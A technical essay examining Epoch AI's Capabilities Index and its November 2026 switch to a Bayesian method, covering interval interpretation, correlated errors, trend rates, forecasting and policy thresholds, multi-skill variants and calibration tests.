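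Counting draws also requires the chains to agree. In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, six of ten chains settled on one solution and four on another. The best AI models had probably passed average humans on abstract puzzles in the majority solution, but were still below them in the other. Pooling all ten chains would have made the resulting probability depend on how many happened to reach each solution. The researchers based their main forecasts on the majority solution instead.

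### Being more capable and scoring higher

In the newsletter, Bogaart and colleagues correctly described the 72% as the chance that Astra is "more capable" than Opus 5.5. It isn't the chance that Astra will get a higher score on the next benchmark, though their statement that the new method shows "how likely one model is to beat another" could suggest that kind of contest.

Elo ratings in chess do predict the results of games. A rating gap that gives one player an expected score of 72% per game still gives 72% after a thousand games, if neither player improves. The index's probability reflects uncertainty about which AI model is more capable, so it should move towards 0% or 100% as evidence accumulates. With four times as much equally good evidence and the same estimated lead, the 72% would become about 88%.

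Predicting which of two models will score higher on a benchmark requires the benchmark's slope and noise level. Suppose model A is known to be exactly three ECI points more capable than model B, and the benchmark's difficulty is halfway between them. With a slope of 0.1, the logistic curve gives expected scores of 53.7% for A and 46.3% for B. If the noise level is 0.1, each score has a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, and the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 14. The expected gap of 7.5 points is therefore 0.53 standard deviations, which gives A only about a 70% chance of scoring higher.

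| A's known lead in ECI points | Slope 0.1, noise 0.1 | Slope 0.1, noise 0.05 | Slope 0.21, noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 70% | 86% | 87% |
| 5 | 81% | 96% | 97% |

Halving the noise raises A's chance of getting the higher score about as much as doubling the slope does, at least near the middle of the curve. On a nearly saturated benchmark, where both AI models should score about 95%, the three-point lead gives A only about a 60% chance of the higher score with a slope and noise level of 0.1. Epoch AI's published curves show the expected score on each benchmark for any ECI, but not how much actual scores vary around it.

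Uncertainty about how far one AI model leads another has little effect on predictions of which will score higher on a single benchmark, because most of the uncertainty in those predictions comes from the benchmark's noise. In the earlier example, with means three points apart and standard deviations of 2, A is 86% likely to be more capable if the errors are independent and 99% likely if they have a correlation of 0.8. A's chance of scoring higher on the mid-range benchmark rises only from about 68% to 70%.

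Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the noise if it is independent from one benchmark to the next. If A's lead is known to be three points, A has about an 86% chance of having the higher average on four such benchmarks, 95% on ten and 99% on twenty. The index can therefore assign a high probability to a ranking even when individual benchmarks often show the opposite order.

But averaging doesn't remove a model's consistent strength in one field, even though the statistical model treats that strength as noise too. Lee found that Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points on the general index but trailed it by three, 164 to 167, on Epoch's separate index for software engineering. The software score was the better guide for someone choosing between the two for programming, however certain Astra's general lead was.

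## How far scores moved and what that means for users of the index

The switch to the Bayesian method moved the scores of AI models stronger than GPT-4 by about one ECI point on average. According to Bogaart and colleagues, it didn't notably change the score of any AI model at the frontier. One point is less than a month of progress at the recent pace, so most comparisons between strong AI models should still hold. But some scores may have moved by more than the average, which also doesn't cover AI models weaker than GPT-4. GPT-4 had an ECI of about 126 under the old method.

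### How much scores moved before the switch

An AI model's ECI can change because Epoch AI changed the method or because new benchmark results came in. Comparing two sets of scores that Epoch AI calculated with the old method shows the effect of new results. One set comes from its analysis of AI models released up to December 2025, and the other from its trend analysis, which used data from 1 September 2026. The table leaves out the two anchor models and averages the size of the changes, whether up or down.

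| AI models in both data sets | Number | Average change in ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than GPT-4, released September to December 2025 | 13 | 1.0 |
| Stronger than GPT-4, released earlier | 57 | 0.5 |
| ECI below 100 in the first data set | 18 | 4.8 |

The new method changed the scores of the 70 stronger AI models by an average of 0.6 points, somewhat more than about eight months of new results had.

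The 18 weakest AI models all moved up. Meta's LLaMA-7B went from 91.4 to 96.0, and Cerebras-GPT-13B from 72.9 to 82.3. Their scores are at least 30 points below the nearest anchor, so a small change in the fit can move them a long way. The first data set also included some AI models from before 2023, which may explain part of the shift. The Bayesian method could easily have moved such scores by several points too, so Epoch's average change of one point can't be used to estimate its effect on them.

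The intervals had also narrowed before the switch. The interval for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 shrank from 18.1 points to 9.3, GPT-5.2's from 8.0 to 3.4, and LLaMA-7B's from 35.0 to 17.8. More data probably explains most of this, although Epoch may also have changed what it resampled. Anyone comparing an interval from early 2026 with one from November would therefore credit the Bayesian method with narrowing that happened before the switch. A fair comparison requires running both methods on the same data. The two methods would probably differ most for AI models with few informative scores, where the bootstrap was least reliable.

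The same problem arises with AI models that entered or left the index. Qwen3-Coder-480B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen Plus were in the first data set but not in the September one, so AI models could drop out even before Epoch tightened its inclusion rule. On the same data, the stricter rule can only remove AI models, because any with four scores between 10% and 90% also meets the old requirement of four scores. If an AI model first got an ECI in November, the cause must be new results or some other change.

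### GPT-6 Astra's rise and Claude Fable 5.2's record

The table shows how GPT-6 Astra's score rose between September and November 2026, alongside the scores of three other leading AI models.

| AI model | 1 September, old method | 16 September, old method | 11 November, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 162 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 164 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 166 | 169 |
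| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 174 |

These figures can't show how much of Astra's rise came from the new method. Applying the old method to the November data and the new method to the September data would help. Even then, the split between method and data could depend on which change is made first, since a new result can have a different effect under each method.

New data probably explains most of Astra's rise, which was between two and four points, given that both scores are rounded. Epoch found that the change of method didn't notably move scores at the frontier. New AI models also tend to have less stable scores. In the comparison above, those released from September 2025 on moved about twice as much as older ones. GPT-5.6 Sol gained between 0.4 and 1.4 points in the first half of September alone, with no change of method. The new method could still have affected Astra by more than the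 published average, because a single AI model can move by three points when the average is one.

Claude Fable 5.2 had no published score under the old method, so its 174 can't be compared with an earlier score. Its lead over Astra is five points in the November scores, but using Astra's September score instead gives a lead of eight points, or about seven months of progress.

A later AI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six AI models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two that lead the index, evidently the pair in the title. Given its place in the top two, GPT-6.2 Astra should have had an ECI of about 169 or more by 17 November, provided GPT-6 Astra's score hadn't fallen, but the ranking doesn't show whether it had passed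 174.

### Whether the measured pace of progress survives

Epoch AI's two main estimates of progress at the frontier both come from scores calculated with the old method. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the highest ECI over time. The best fit rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that. In September 2026, it instead fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning AI models, which rose by 14 and 6 points a year respectively.

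Epoch AI listed no refit of either trend among its new publications from 4 November to 3 December. It could have updated an existing page without adding an item to the list, but it did not include a revised rate with the announcement in its newsletter.

Shifts of about one point are too small to remove the difference between the two September rates, which before rounding are 14.2 points a year for reasoning models and 6.4 for non-reasoning models. If the new method raised the first reasoning model on the trend by one point and lowered the last by one, with steadily changing shifts in between, the reasoning rate would fall to 13.0. If the opposite happened to non-reasoning models, their rate would rise to 7.4. Reasoning models would still have advanced about 1.8 times as fast. For non-reasoning models to have the higher rate, the shifts would have to be much larger and line up with release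 dates.

Evidence from outside the index also points to an acceleration. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested how well eight types of trend predicted later results on four measures of capability. It found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of them: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index built from mathematics problems. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across these three. METR's time horizons don't use Epoch's statistical model, so the change of method can't affect the result for that measure.

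The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML gives AI models only five attempts and no external tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models appeared. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers have trained their models heavily. The speed-up may therefore be smaller in other kinds of work.

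The date of the change is much less certain than its direction. In the analysis of data up to December 2025, the 90% interval for the breakpoint ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the ratio of the two rates from 1.3 to 3.1. A revised set of scores could move the best estimate of the breakpoint by several months without contradicting the original finding.

Fable 5.2 scored 174, well above the September trend, which gives an ECI of 167.9 for 9 November with a 90% prediction interval of about 164.3 to 173.9. The score is right at the upper limit of that interval. If the trend continued unchanged, about one new record-holder in 20 would exceed the limit by chance, and each further release adds another chance of this happening. A one-point effect from the new method would also be enough to move Fable 5.2 from just inside the interval to just outside it. Bogaart and colleagues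 rightly describe its score as a single data point.

Whether Astra was ahead of the trend depends on which of its scores is used. The trend value for mid-September was 165.8, almost exactly Astra's score at the time. Its November score of 169 is about three points above that trend value, though still within the prediction interval.

Adding Astra at 169 and Fable 5.2 at 174 to the 13 record-holders on Epoch's trend would raise the rate from 14.2 to about 15.8 points a year. This rough estimate assumes a mid-September date for Astra, leaves out Fable 5.1, which may also have set a record, and mixes scores from the two methods. Lowering both new scores by one point to allow for the change of method would give 15.5 points a year. A proper refit would use Bayesian scores for all the AI models.

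### Why a trend needs whole posterior draws

The errors in published ECIs are correlated because the scores share benchmarks and anchors. Treating their intervals as separate error bars is therefore wrong when fitting a line to the scores, just as it is when comparing two AI models.

Suppose one AI model has an ECI of 160 and another, released a year later, has 174, each with a standard deviation of two points. The estimated rate of progress is 14 points a year. The 90% interval for that rate runs from 9.3 to 18.7 if the errors in the two scores are independent, but only from 11.9 to 16.1 if they have a correlation of 0.8.

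Shared errors can also make a trend less certain than separate error bars suggest. If Epoch has underestimated the distance between the anchor models, every rate on the ECI scale is too high, and adding more AI models doesn't average this error away. The next table shows how changing only the distance between the anchors affects Epoch's rounded rates.

| Distance between the anchors in a draw | Reasoning models, points a year | Non-reasoning models, points a year | Ratio |
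|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter than average | 15.6 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| 10% longer than average | 12.7 | 5.5 | 2.3 |

Dividing the highest reasoning rate by the lowest non-reasoning rate would give a ratio of 2.9, and dividing the lowest reasoning rate by the highest non-reasoning rate would give 1.9, but neither combination occurs in any of the three draws. Calculating the ratio within each draw shows that this particular error does not affect it.

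A Bayesian trend should therefore come from fitting the line separately in each complete posterior draw, much as Epoch AI did with its 500 bootstrap samples in September. To predict the next record-holder, Epoch also allowed for how far AI models scatter around the line. Each sample gave a bell-shaped distribution with somewhat heavier tails than a normal distribution, and Epoch averaged the 500 distributions. The same calculation could use the 4,000 posterior draws instead. In its earlier analysis of the 2024 acceleration, Epoch resampled the data set and identified the record-holders again each time. That shows how much the trend depends on which AI models are included, but it apparently treats each ECI score as exact.

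### Forecasts, spending rules and laboratory versions

Small changes in the index can change how a forecasting question resolves. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* divides answers into ranges five points wide. Fable 5.2's score of 174 falls in the range from 170 up to, but not including, 175. If its unrounded score is 174.4, a rise of 0.6 points would change the winning answer.

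If Epoch revises its method, rescales the scores or updates the benchmarks, the answer to the forecasting question depends on the latest official scores at the end of the year. If the meaning of the scores changes, the person resolving the question may adjust them to be comparable with the earlier ones or declare the result ambiguous. Epoch kept the same anchors and logistic curve in November, so there is a good case for using the official scores without adjustment. Forecasters who made their predictions under the old method would then be judged on scores from the new one.

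A fixed threshold in policy carries a longer-lasting risk. One proposal from November 2026 ties spending on AI safety to an ECI of 205, which is 31 points above Fable 5.2's record and a little over two years away at 14 points a year. Small errors in the anchors have a large effect on scores that high. If new results increased the estimated distance between the anchors by 10% and changed nothing else, the same AI model would fall from 205 to 130 + 75/1.1, or about 198, a drop equal to roughly half a year of progress.

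The uncertainty at that level could also be large. If the AI model and both anchors had independent errors of one point before conversion to the ECI scale, an ECI of 205 would have a standard deviation of 4.8 points. With a bell-shaped posterior, a published score of exactly 205 would mean only a 50% probability that the AI model had passed the threshold. Requiring a 95% probability would delay the trigger until the score reached about 213. A spending rule should therefore specify the required probability and how to convert the threshold if Epoch changes its anchors or method.

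Anthropic uses its own adaptation of the index to look for signs that AI development is accelerating. The web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* summarises how the company used it to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. The internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own, and adds Epoch's public data. Few models and benchmarks appear in both collections, so the two scales are only weakly linked, and an internal score of 170 could represent more or less capability than a public ECI of 170.

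Anthropic divides the rate of progress after a chosen AI model by the rate before it. The result depends heavily on that choice:

| Breakpoint | Rate before, internal points a year | Rate after, internal points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier rates resemble Epoch's 14 points a year, but that doesn't make the two scales interchangeable. Stretching the whole internal scale wouldn't affect the ratios, but an error in Mythos Preview's score alone would change them. That score was quite uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. The ratio of 4.3 is especially uncertain because the latest breakpoint leaves the shortest period for measuring the new rate. All three ratios indicate an acceleration, which Anthropic attributed to advances by human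 researchers rather than to AI speeding up its own development.

OpenAI also has a version, the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index (OECI), which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety report on those models. Because three indices with similar names are in use, the initials "ECI" alone don't identify the source of a score.

### What to record when citing a score

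A citation of an ECI score should give the date of the data, the version of the index and the 90% interval, as in "Claude Fable 5: Epoch's general ECI, 162.5 (90% range 159.3 to 165.8), old bootstrap method, data from 1 September 2026." For scores since 4 November, the citation should name the Bayesian method and call the range a credible interval.

Users need the date even when the method stays the same, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in. Anyone tracking progress over time should save the full table of scores, or download all of them again on the same day, rather than add each new record to a list of old ones. Anyone comparing two AI models should use scores from the same fit and include the probability that one is more capable, if Epoch has published it.

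## What the new uncertainty estimates leave out

A 90% credible interval has a 90% probability of containing an AI model's ECI only if the statistical model is right. Epoch's calculation assumes a single capability value for each AI model, a logistic curve and independent errors. The interval doesn't account for the chance that these assumptions are wrong.

More data can make the uncertainty intervals less reliable. Suppose an AI model's ECI has a posterior standard deviation of 2 points, and flaws in the statistical model add an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The 90% interval would then contain the right value only 64% of the time. Four times as much data would halve the posterior standard deviation but leave the other error unchanged, so the narrower interval would contain the right value only 40% of the time.

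The Bayesian fit does include uncertainty about difficulties and slopes, which testing organisations have often ignored. Mislevy, Sheehan and Wingersky (1994) warned in *Dealing With Uncertainty About Item Parameters* that treating the estimated properties of test questions as exact can make ability estimates biased and overconfident. Epoch avoids this by estimating difficulties and slopes together with capabilities, as the old bootstrap did.

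### One number for many skills

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives simplicity as the main reason for using a single scale, since ways of combining different benchmarks were largely untested. There is decent evidence that benchmark scores share a strong common factor. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones, so AI models that do well in one field usually do well in others.

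But Epoch AI cautions in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that sparse data spanning many years raise these correlations, because AI models released years apart differ on almost any task. If two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73 only because both depend on general capability, the correlation would fall to 0.40 among AI models whose capabilities are half as spread out, and to 0.14 among those a quarter as spread out. The single scale is therefore much better at separating old AI models from new ones than at separating models of similar capability.

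Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for the most variation. It found one large component and a second that was barely larger than random data would produce. The second combined strength in agentic tasks, in which an AI model works through many steps, with weakness in vision and mathematics. Other researchers disagree about the number of dimensions. The *ADELE technical blog* reports that in 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors while Ilic found only one, and it attributes such conflicts partly to collections of tests that weren't diverse enough.

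### The version with four skills

In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab extended Barry's earlier Bayesian version of the index to four skills in order to compare AI models with people, which a single scale does badly. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles and near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite.

In this version, each test-taker has four abilities, s₁ to s₄, and each benchmark has four positive weights, w₁ to w₄, called loadings:

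expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ − d)))

Here d is the benchmark's difficulty and g is the score from random guessing. A strong skill can make up for a weak one. If a benchmark has loadings of 1 and 0.5 on two skills and almost nothing on the others, an AI model with abilities of 2 and 0 has about the same expected score as one with 0 and 4. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but that fit didn't converge.

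The lab named each skill after the benchmarks that depend on it most. It included nine groups of people as test-takers, from average people to committees of experts.

| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Leading AI models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP | Above every group |
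| Agentic Capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but without direct test results |

The result for science mostly reflects how much AI models can recall. Skilled generalists score 22% on the hardest part of GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing. The result for Legacy QA is even less informative, because nobody had tested a leading AI model on the benchmarks that best define this skill.

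Estimating four skills takes far more data than estimating one. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, or about six per test-taker, and repeated runs initially produced two different sets of skills. The lab therefore assumed that experts were at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that each new release in a family of AI models would probably improve on the last. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same set of skills.

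Four of the runs reached the second solution, which fitted the scores equally well but put the human groups in different places. On the agentic scale, the groups were 2.7 units lower on average. That is a large shift, since the lab counted an AI model's ability as well estimated if its standard deviation was below 0.33. The second solution also changed the estimates for 18 older or smaller AI models. Estimates for the leading models hardly changed, but the forecast dates for AI overtaking people moved by months or years. An interval calculated from either solution alone would leave out this uncertainty.

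The four-skill version predicted left-out scores much better than a single-scale version, by a margin about 30 times its estimated uncertainty. But this comparison included people, for whom a single scale works especially badly. Epoch's index covers only AI models, so adding skills might improve its predictions much less.

### Separate scores for mathematics and software

Epoch AI's domain-specific scores also show differences that a single number doesn't show. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a record score of 170 in mathematics, although the model trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general ECI of 170 would be expected to do.

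Which of two AI models is more capable in general can depend on how much weight each field gets. Suppose a rival to Astra scores 167 in software and 163 in mathematics. If those were the only two fields, Astra would have the higher average if mathematics had more than 30% of the weight, and the rival would if it had less. Epoch's probabilities that one AI model is more capable than another don't account for uncertainty about how to weight the fields.

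The September domain scores predate the Bayesian method, and the current ones use it only in part. Epoch AI takes each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the Bayesian fit, then estimates each AI model's capability in a domain by least squares. To calculate a 90% range, it typically takes 1,000 posterior draws of the benchmarks' properties and, for each draw, resamples the AI model's results in that domain ten times.

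Resampling works poorly here because an AI model may have results on only two benchmarks in a field. If one result implies an ECI of 160 and the other 170, a quarter of the resamples contain only the first result and a quarter only the second. If both imply 165, resampling adds no width to the range, although they could easily match by chance.

The cybersecurity score differs more from the new method. It starts from a separate least-squares fit that includes the additional cybersecurity benchmarks, and its ranges come from 200 bootstrap samples of the benchmarks' properties. The direct comparisons that Epoch introduced in November therefore don't automatically apply to any of these fields.

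### Benchmarks that repeat the same evidence

The Bayesian method assumes that, for a given capability, an AI model's errors on different benchmarks are independent. Two benchmarks with similar programming tasks can violate this assumption, because an AI model that is unusually good at such tasks will beat its expected score on both.

In the extreme case, the two benchmarks always produce the same error. If the slope and noise level are both 0.1, a single score near 50% gives an ECI estimate with a standard error of about 4 points. The likelihood treats the second score as independent evidence, which reduces the standard error to 4/√2, or 2.8 points. But the second score adds no information, so the true standard error is still 4. The 90% interval therefore extends 4.7 points on either side of the estimate instead of 6.6, and it contains the true ECI only 76% of the time.

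For n equally informative benchmarks whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula is:

actual error = 4 × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n)

| Number of benchmarks | Correlation between errors | Error if treated as independent | Actual error | How often a 90% interval is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points | 76% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 77% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.3 points | 2.4 points | 61% |
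| 20 | 0.3 | 0.9 points | 2.3 points | 47% |

Even a modest correlation matters when there are many benchmarks. With a correlation of 0.3, the actual error never falls below 2.2 points, no matter how many similar benchmarks Epoch adds.

Epoch's separate noise levels can reduce the weight of each mathematics benchmark, but the fit still treats ten such benchmarks as ten independent pieces of evidence. The problem is probably worst for AI models with most of their results in one field. If an AI model has results in many fields, its strengths and weaknesses tend to offset each other.

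Some strengths are shared across a developer's models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software benchmarks than their general scores predicted. They did worse than predicted in mathematics, although Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. The errors in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also had patterns that a single capability didn't explain.

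These strengths can bias a benchmark's estimated difficulty. Suppose four equally informative results determine the difficulty of a software benchmark, and three come from Claude models that perform on it as if they were five ECI points more capable. The estimated difficulty would be 3.75 points too low. Judged by that benchmark alone, another developer's model would then seem 3.75 points less capable than it is. A fourth Claude model with the same strength would increase the error, even though the extra data would narrow the interval.

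METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which Barry wrote before joining Epoch, describes two techniques for related tasks that Epoch could adapt. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so four related tasks together count as two. Its bootstrap resamples whole families first, then tasks, then attempts. In a Bayesian fit, Epoch could add an error term shared by all of an AI model's results in one field, and estimate the size of such errors from the data. That would add parameters, which are hard to estimate with so few scores per AI model.

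### Whether ECI points are equal units

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that these steps are equal only by assumption. The ECI's equal steps come from the logistic curve, much as those of traditional IQ scales come from fitting people's ranks to a bell curve.

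A change of scale makes the argument concrete. Let K be a measure of capability that equals 1 at an ECI of 130 and doubles every ten ECI points. Epoch's formula then becomes:

expected score = K^a / (K^a + L^a)

Here L is the benchmark's difficulty on the new scale, and a is 14.4 times its slope. The expected scores are exactly the same as before, but a rise from ECI 130 to 140 adds 1 to K, while a rise from 160 to 170 adds 8. Progress that is steady in ECI is therefore exponential in K. We can't tell from benchmark scores which scale better measures capability.

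K rises whenever the ECI does, so the probability that one AI model is more capable than another is the same on both scales. Equal units therefore matter for claims about the pace of progress, but not for Epoch's direct comparisons between models.

Lewis concedes that using a different curve for all benchmarks would mainly change details, such as the size of the gap between two particular AI models. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the AI models' ranks, so a plot of ranks shows much the same broad trend. This fits the earlier finding that a cut-off straight line predicted held-out scores about as well as the logistic curve. But a high correlation is only weak support for equal units. If AI models were spread evenly between ECI 130 and 170, their ECIs would correlate at 0.94 with K, despite the eightfold difference in step size.

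Lewis's more serious objection is to using the same shape of curve for every benchmark. The slope can differ between benchmarks, but within each one, going from 50% to 73% must take the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. It would be surprising if this held for chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks alike. Without this assumption, the data can rank AI models but can't determine how far apart they are.

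The shape could affect whether progress seems to speed up. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards were about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the old method's penalty on extreme values. Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models, so some of the apparent acceleration could come from a change in the tests. METR's time horizons might have a similar distortion, because METR also combined short, simple tasks with longer ones.

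Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since newer benchmarks may be better at separating AI models. Epoch's switch doesn't resolve this, because the Bayesian fit uses the same curve. One useful test would be to estimate each AI model's capability only from benchmarks published before its release. If the acceleration largely disappeared, Lewis's explanation would be much more plausible.

### What happened when Barry changed METR's assumptions

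Barry's work for METR illustrates how much modelling choices can affect estimates. METR fits a logistic curve to each AI model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. Barry tried eleven alternatives, including curves with thicker tails and methods that assume no particular formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimated task length for a 50% success rate varied by a factor of about 1.5, and for an 80% success rate by a factor of 2.

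The table shows how some other changes affected the 50% figure for Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours under METR's standard method.

| Change | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjust for noise in the estimated task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes, with very large uncertainty |

The first result is odd because better performance on short tasks lowers the estimate. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper, which lowers the task length at which it crosses 50%.

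Faulty questions could cause a similar problem in the ECI. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, an AI model whose capability is 50 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 99.3%. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, the model will score about 94.4%, which suggests a capability only 28 points above the difficulty. According to Lewis, Epoch adjusts for benchmarks whose highest achievable score is below 100%, but the adjustment is only as good as the estimate of that maximum.

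In Barry's analysis, most reasonable changes kept the results within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. The intervals account for the choice of tasks, which he considered the largest source of uncertainty, but not for the noise in task lengths.

These percentages don't apply to the ECI, which combines benchmarks differently. But Opus 4.6 was especially sensitive because it was near the upper limit of METR's tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 is in a similar position on many of Epoch's benchmarks. Epoch could make a similar comparison by publishing the leading AI models' scores under several plausible curves.

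### Selective reporting, optimisation and missing results

A likelihood can correct for results that developers choose not to publish only if it models why they are missing. If a developer tests an AI model on ten benchmarks, each score has an error of ten percentage points, and the developer publishes only the five results that most exceed expectations, the published scores will average 7.4 points too high. With a slope of 0.1 and scores near 50%, that raises the estimated ECI by about three points. The 90% interval from five results would extend about three points on either side of the estimate, so the right value would be close to its lower end.

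Epoch AI's own tests and the independent leaderboards reduce this bias because they include both good and bad scores. In the example, adding five such results would halve the bias to 1.5 points. Measuring the remaining bias would require a developer's unpublished results or a complete set of independent tests.

Missing results cause bias when they are missing because they were, or would have been, unusually low. The fit can handle gaps where testers skipped easy benchmarks for strong AI models. Whether a gap causes bias sometimes also depends on how general capability is defined. As Lewis understands it, Epoch leaves out vision benchmarks when it scores AI models that can't process images. Counting those benchmarks as zero would lower the estimates considerably. Both choices are defensible, but the resulting estimates measure different things.

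Developers can also train an AI model specifically to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that this may inflate some scores, and that open-weight AI models, whose parameters anyone can download, may have been optimised more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the index understates how far they trail the best proprietary models. Epoch's own benchmark runs don't solve this problem, because an AI model trained for a benchmark will do well no matter who runs the test.

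The effect of special training for a benchmark on the index depends on which developers do it. If every AI model gained equally, the fit would mostly lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty, and comparisons between models would change little. If only recent models gained, their higher scores would look like progress in general capability. Private benchmarks can help detect this, although a gap between public and private results isn't proof of special training. In METR's data, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was lower on private tasks almost entirely because the model did well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks, and Barry suspected that the small number of tasks explained the gap.

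### How to test whether the intervals are well calibrated

If 90% intervals are well calibrated, about 90% of them contain the right value. Nobody can check this directly for the ECI because an AI model's true capability is never observable. But Epoch can check the predictions for benchmark scores:

1. Hide some of the scores and refit the index without them.
2. For each hidden score, calculate a 90% prediction interval from the posterior draws, including the benchmark's noise.
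3. Count how many hidden scores fall within their intervals.

Hiding a tenth of the scores in the launch-era data would give about 112 to check. If the intervals were well calibrated and the errors independent, about 101 of them should fall inside their intervals, and a count between 95 and 107 would be unsurprising. A count of 85 would be strong evidence that the intervals were too narrow.

This test isn't very sensitive to errors in the capability intervals, because benchmark noise accounts for much of the width of a prediction interval. Suppose the stated standard deviation of an AI model's ECI is 2 points but should be 4. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a noise level of 0.1, about 81% of the model's mid-range scores would still fall within their 90% prediction intervals. Detecting smaller errors would take several hundred scores.

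Hiding scores at random also makes prediction too easy when benchmarks are related. If Epoch hides one software result but keeps five others, those five reveal the AI model's strength in software. Barry avoided this problem in his work for METR by hiding a whole family of tasks at a time. Under that test, a curve with one slope for all AI models predicted better than METR's standard version, which estimates a separate slope for each. Epoch could hide all of an AI model's software results and predict them from the rest. If the prediction intervals were right for scores hidden at random but too narrow for whole fields, that would suggest correlated errors.

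Simulation can test the capability intervals themselves, as it could have tested the old ranges. To see what happens when the assumptions are violated, Epoch could generate artificial scores from AI models with several skills, define general capability as a fixed average of those skills, and fit its single-scale index to the scores. It could then count how often the 90% intervals contained the known average, and how often an AI model given a 72% chance of being more capable than another really was. The results would show how much the violation harms the estimates, though they would depend on how realistic the simulated skills were.

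Intervals can also be too wide. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab checked its four-skill version, the observed scores fell near the middle of their predicted ranges too often. This may not apply to Epoch's version, which has fewer skills and different priors. If the lab checked the statistical model against the same scores it used to fit it, that alone could have made the predictions look better than they would for new results.

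Epoch AI's methodology lists convergence checks for the Bayesian method but no test on held-out scores or measure of calibration. The held-out tests in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measured the typical size of the old method's errors, not whether its uncertainty ranges had the right width.

Good calibration on existing scores wouldn't validate a forecast. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compared four statistical models that fitted METR's data about equally well and had nearly identical calibration. The models gave similar estimates of past progress but very different forecasts. The most useful check on ECI-based forecasts would be to record predictions with their intervals before new AI models come out, then count how many results fall inside those intervals.
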